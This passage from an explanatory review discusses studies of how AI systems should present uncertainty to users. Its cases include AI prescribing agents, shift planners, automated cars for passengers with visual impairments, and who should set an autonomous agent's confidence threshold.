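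The program's confidence was the main influence on how much people changed their answers. Their self-rated numeracy had no significant effect. People also rated explanations that included uncertainty better in several respects, and preferred the version that gave the count of similar residents. But participants rated their own numeracy at about 4.6 out of 6 on average, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with numbers. Most participants were also decades younger than the residents they imagined themselves to be.

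Numeracy may affect how well people use information about uncertainty, even if it does not affect whether they accept a prediction. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of skin cancer screening by Cao, Liu and Huang, in which age and familiarity with statistics influenced how well people made decisions with an AI system.

The main evidence on tolerance of ambiguity comes from the exploratory analysis of the wine-inspection experiment. People less tolerant of ambiguity strayed further from the program's scores when they saw margins of error.

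People's roles and the stakes also seem likely to matter, though the evidence is mainly what people say they would want. Vorm, in *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, showed graduate students in human-computer interaction five imaginary systems, including one that recommends cancer treatments and one that suggests restaurants. The students wrote down what they would ask each system before following its advice. They concluded that the information people want depends on the user's role, how critical the decision is and how far the system relies on outside data.

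Overall, the students gave questions about uncertain data moderate priority, below questions about how recent the data were and why the system preferred its recommendation. Their answers are useful for deciding what to test, but they are predictions by people who study interfaces, and the professionals who would use such systems may want something else. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) write in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it remains unclear how intelligence and security analysts use the uncertainty information that AI systems give them. Their report describes planned interviews to find out.

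Time pressure may well make people want less detail, but the vehicle-selection experiments described earlier measured its effect on accuracy, not on which display people wanted. LaRocco and colleagues also did not test how clinicians would feel about reviewing an uncertain case in less time than they wanted, when a list of drugs might become a burden.

Liability was the main concern in the clinicians' written comments. Some refused to use an AI prescriber if they would be responsible for its mistakes, and one thought clinicians who took on liability should be paid extra. The survey also described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug the AI prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5, and on average held organisations more responsible than the clinician and the patient in every version of the story.

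In the two versions where the agent disclosed its confidence and the clinician agreed with the prescription, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points more responsibility when the agent's confidence was low than when it was high. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison, but it fits the familiar reasoning that someone who proceeds after a warning is more to blame than someone who was never warned.

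A message about uncertainty can therefore move some responsibility from the system's maker to its user. To protect itself, a company might display low confidence more often than is useful, and a clinician might prefer not to see a doubt they have no time to resolve. These are only possibilities, because the researchers did not examine whether clinicians who worried more about liability wanted different displays.

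### Passengers who wanted less and passengers who wanted more

Passengers in automated cars differ in how much they want to hear, even when none of them can take over the driving. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, had 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, watch videos of a simulated ride. In one version, the car played only basic safety-related sounds. A fuller version also announced turns, progress and delays, and the fullest also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

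Average trust rose from 3.10 to 3.97 out of 5 when the car added information about the journey, and was 3.94 when it also described landmarks. Sighted participants found the two fuller versions about equally practical. Those with visual impairments gained more from the information about the journey but rated the fullest version as less practical.

Even within the smaller group, people disagreed. One participant with a visual impairment wanted to turn off the sightseeing commentary. Another, who is blind, wanted much more information, including the car's speed and how much of the journey was complete. A design based on the average preference of people with visual impairments would have suited neither of them.

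A sighted participant raised a different problem. When they saw a pedestrian but did not promptly hear the sound for one, they worried that the car had missed the person. A passenger who had never heard such sounds would have had no reason to worry. The more a system usually reports, the more readily users may take its silence as a sign that it has missed something.

This experiment varied the amount of information but included no messages about uncertainty. Colley and colleagues left them out because people with visual impairments could not take control of the car. They assumed, without testing it, that such messages would not be useful to these passengers. A passenger who can't drive might still want to know that the car is unsure whether it has stopped at the right entrance, because they can ask someone before getting out.

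### When people like what does not help them

Andre and Wickens's 1995 article *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them* is about the gap between what users prefer and what they perform best with. Such a gap can arise because people judge a display by what they notice while using it, such as how quickly they can read it. They are less likely to notice the errors it caused or prevented, especially if nobody tells them the right answer.

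In the other half of the nurse-scheduling study, for example, the program suggested six changes to a shift plan, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone did this once with a short reason under each suggestion and once without. Of 49 remarks about explanations, 32 were positive and four negative, and several people said the reasons made them trust the system more.

The reasons had almost no measurable effect on what participants decided. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident. But eye-tracking glasses showed that participants given reasons spent more of their viewing time on the suggestions (23.7% versus 18.8%) and less on the shift plan itself (63.5% versus 71.2%). Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the reasons as reassurance instead of evaluating them.

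The evidence for this is incomplete. Reading extra text takes time, so some of the shift in viewing time would have happened even if people had checked the plan just as carefully. The researchers also counted how many suggestions people accepted, but not whether they were right to accept them. We can conclude that people's enthusiasm for the reasons was a poor guide to how the reasons affected their decisions, but not that the reasons made the plans worse.

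Users can also undervalue a format that helps them. Participants in the image-labelling experiment earned slightly more with sets than with guesses but did not value the sets more, so a company that chose features by what customers would pay for might have dropped them.

Whether users like a display still matters, because they may refuse to use a system they dislike. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2020 study by Siegling in which participants preferred AI systems that disclosed their uncertainty and lost less trust in them after a failure. Disclosure could therefore keep people using a system after its first visible mistake. Whether they should depends on how often it makes mistakes, which preference ratings don't measure.

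Designers can also learn from complaints what a message needs to contain. The planner who asked what to do with the uncertainty had identified a fault in the display that an accuracy score would not have revealed. After revising the message, designers can measure whether it improves decisions.

### Detail on demand

If users disagree about how much they want to know, a system could begin with a short answer and let them open the rest. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend this for uncertainty in shift planning, although they did not test it. Experienced planners would not have to see the shaded band, but anyone who wanted it could open it.

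People have to decide whether to look at more detail before they know what it will show. When people could choose their level of detail in the vehicle-selection experiments, they asked for more on only 41% of missions, and higher stakes made no difference. If the underwater vehicle's operator opened the list of explanations equally rarely, and no more often when the vehicle had a fault, they would miss about three in five warnings of a possible fault.

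The short answer therefore has to include anything that could change what the user does. For example, "Probably a position fix; fault not ruled out" gives the operator a reason to open the full list of explanations, and the screen can hide the others until then. This makes the short answer a little longer for everyone, including people who would prefer one simple sentence.

### Settings that users choose

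Another remedy is to let users decide how confident the system must be before it reports something. This works well if they bear the consequences themselves. For example, a passenger who turns off messages about minor delays misses only information they chose not to receive.

The underwater vehicle shows what can go wrong elsewhere. Its operator should check for a fault whenever the probability of one is above 2%. Suppose well-calibrated software reports a 5% chance of a fault on each of 100 ascents, so about five of them have one. If the operator gets tired of the messages and raises the reporting threshold to 10%, they will see none of these warnings.

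The operator now avoids 100 checks, of which 95 would have found nothing and five would have found a fault. If missing a fault is as bad as doing 50 checks, the new setting saves 100 checks but does harm equal to 250. It will seem like an improvement on most days, because the operator notices each avoided check at once and may not learn about a missed fault for months. A designer could let the operator change how the message appears, or delay it until a pause in other work, without letting them turn it off.

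### Displays that adapt

Software could also learn what each user wants. Colley and colleagues favour this approach for passengers with visual impairments, because designers can't build a separate interface for every combination of needs. The software might learn to leave out the sightseeing commentary for one passenger and describe the destination in detail for another, and a wrong guess about these preferences would do little harm.

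Adapting messages about uncertainty is riskier, because an algorithm that learns from users' ratings may hide justified warnings, as with the passenger displays described earlier. The nurse planners would probably have trained it to remove the band, whether or not the band could have improved their plans. Two people who share a job could also see different screens. An operator taking over at the end of a shift might not realise that their colleague had never seen the list of possible faults.

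The prescriber survey suggests adapting the display to the case instead. The same clinicians changed their preferred screen substantially when the reason for the agent's uncertainty changed, but the researchers found no clear differences between groups of clinicians. A system could follow this pattern by showing competing drugs in ambiguous cases and stating when it had data on few similar patients, without learning anything about individual clinicians.

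To do this, the agent must correctly identify why it is uncertain. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real patients often present several kinds of uncertainty at once, and that software may not separate them reliably. If the agent mistakes a rare patient for an ambiguous case, it will display a list of percentages that nobody has validated for such patients. A safer design might always state how many similar patients the agent has learned from, and let the clinician decide how much to trust the list.

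### Who sets the threshold

These remedies leave open how sure an autonomous system must be before it acts without asking. When LaRocco and colleagues asked who should have primary responsibility for setting this threshold, no single answer won a majority. A combined 59.5% chose a regulator, a regulator whose threshold clinicians could review or adjust, an independent clinical board, or a body that includes patients and other interested groups. About 35% chose the hospital, the reviewing clinician or some other arrangement, and only 5.3% chose the AI company. The 59.5% is the researchers' own grouping, and respondents in it might disagree strongly about which of these bodies should decide.

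The clinicians' reluctance to leave the decision to the company is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on whose losses count. Suppose a clinician's review takes 1 unit of effort and always catches a mistake, while a wrong prescription does 100 units of harm to the patient. A well-calibrated agent should then prescribe without review only when its confidence is above 0.99, by the same rule as for a robot deciding whether to ask for help.

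Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a mistake but the full cost of a review. Its expected loss from acting alone would be 10 × (1 − p), so it would set the threshold at 0.90. At a confidence of 0.95, its agent would prescribe without asking, even though the expected harm to the patient is 5 units and a review would cost only 1.

Other parties would be biased too. The clinicians who review the cases might lower the threshold to reduce their workload, or raise it if they expected to take the blame. A regulator might set it too high, because people would blame it for a harmful prescription it had allowed but seldom for delays caused by unnecessary reviews.

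Whoever chooses the threshold also depends on the developer for evidence that the agent's confidence is accurate. LaRocco and colleagues note that current US regulation focuses on a model's overall performance and does not require calibrated confidence for each prescription. If the agent's confidence were too high, an outside board could set the threshold at 0.99 and still let through far more than one error in a hundred. The board would need records of how often prescriptions that met the threshold were right, with separate figures for patient groups that are rare in the training data.
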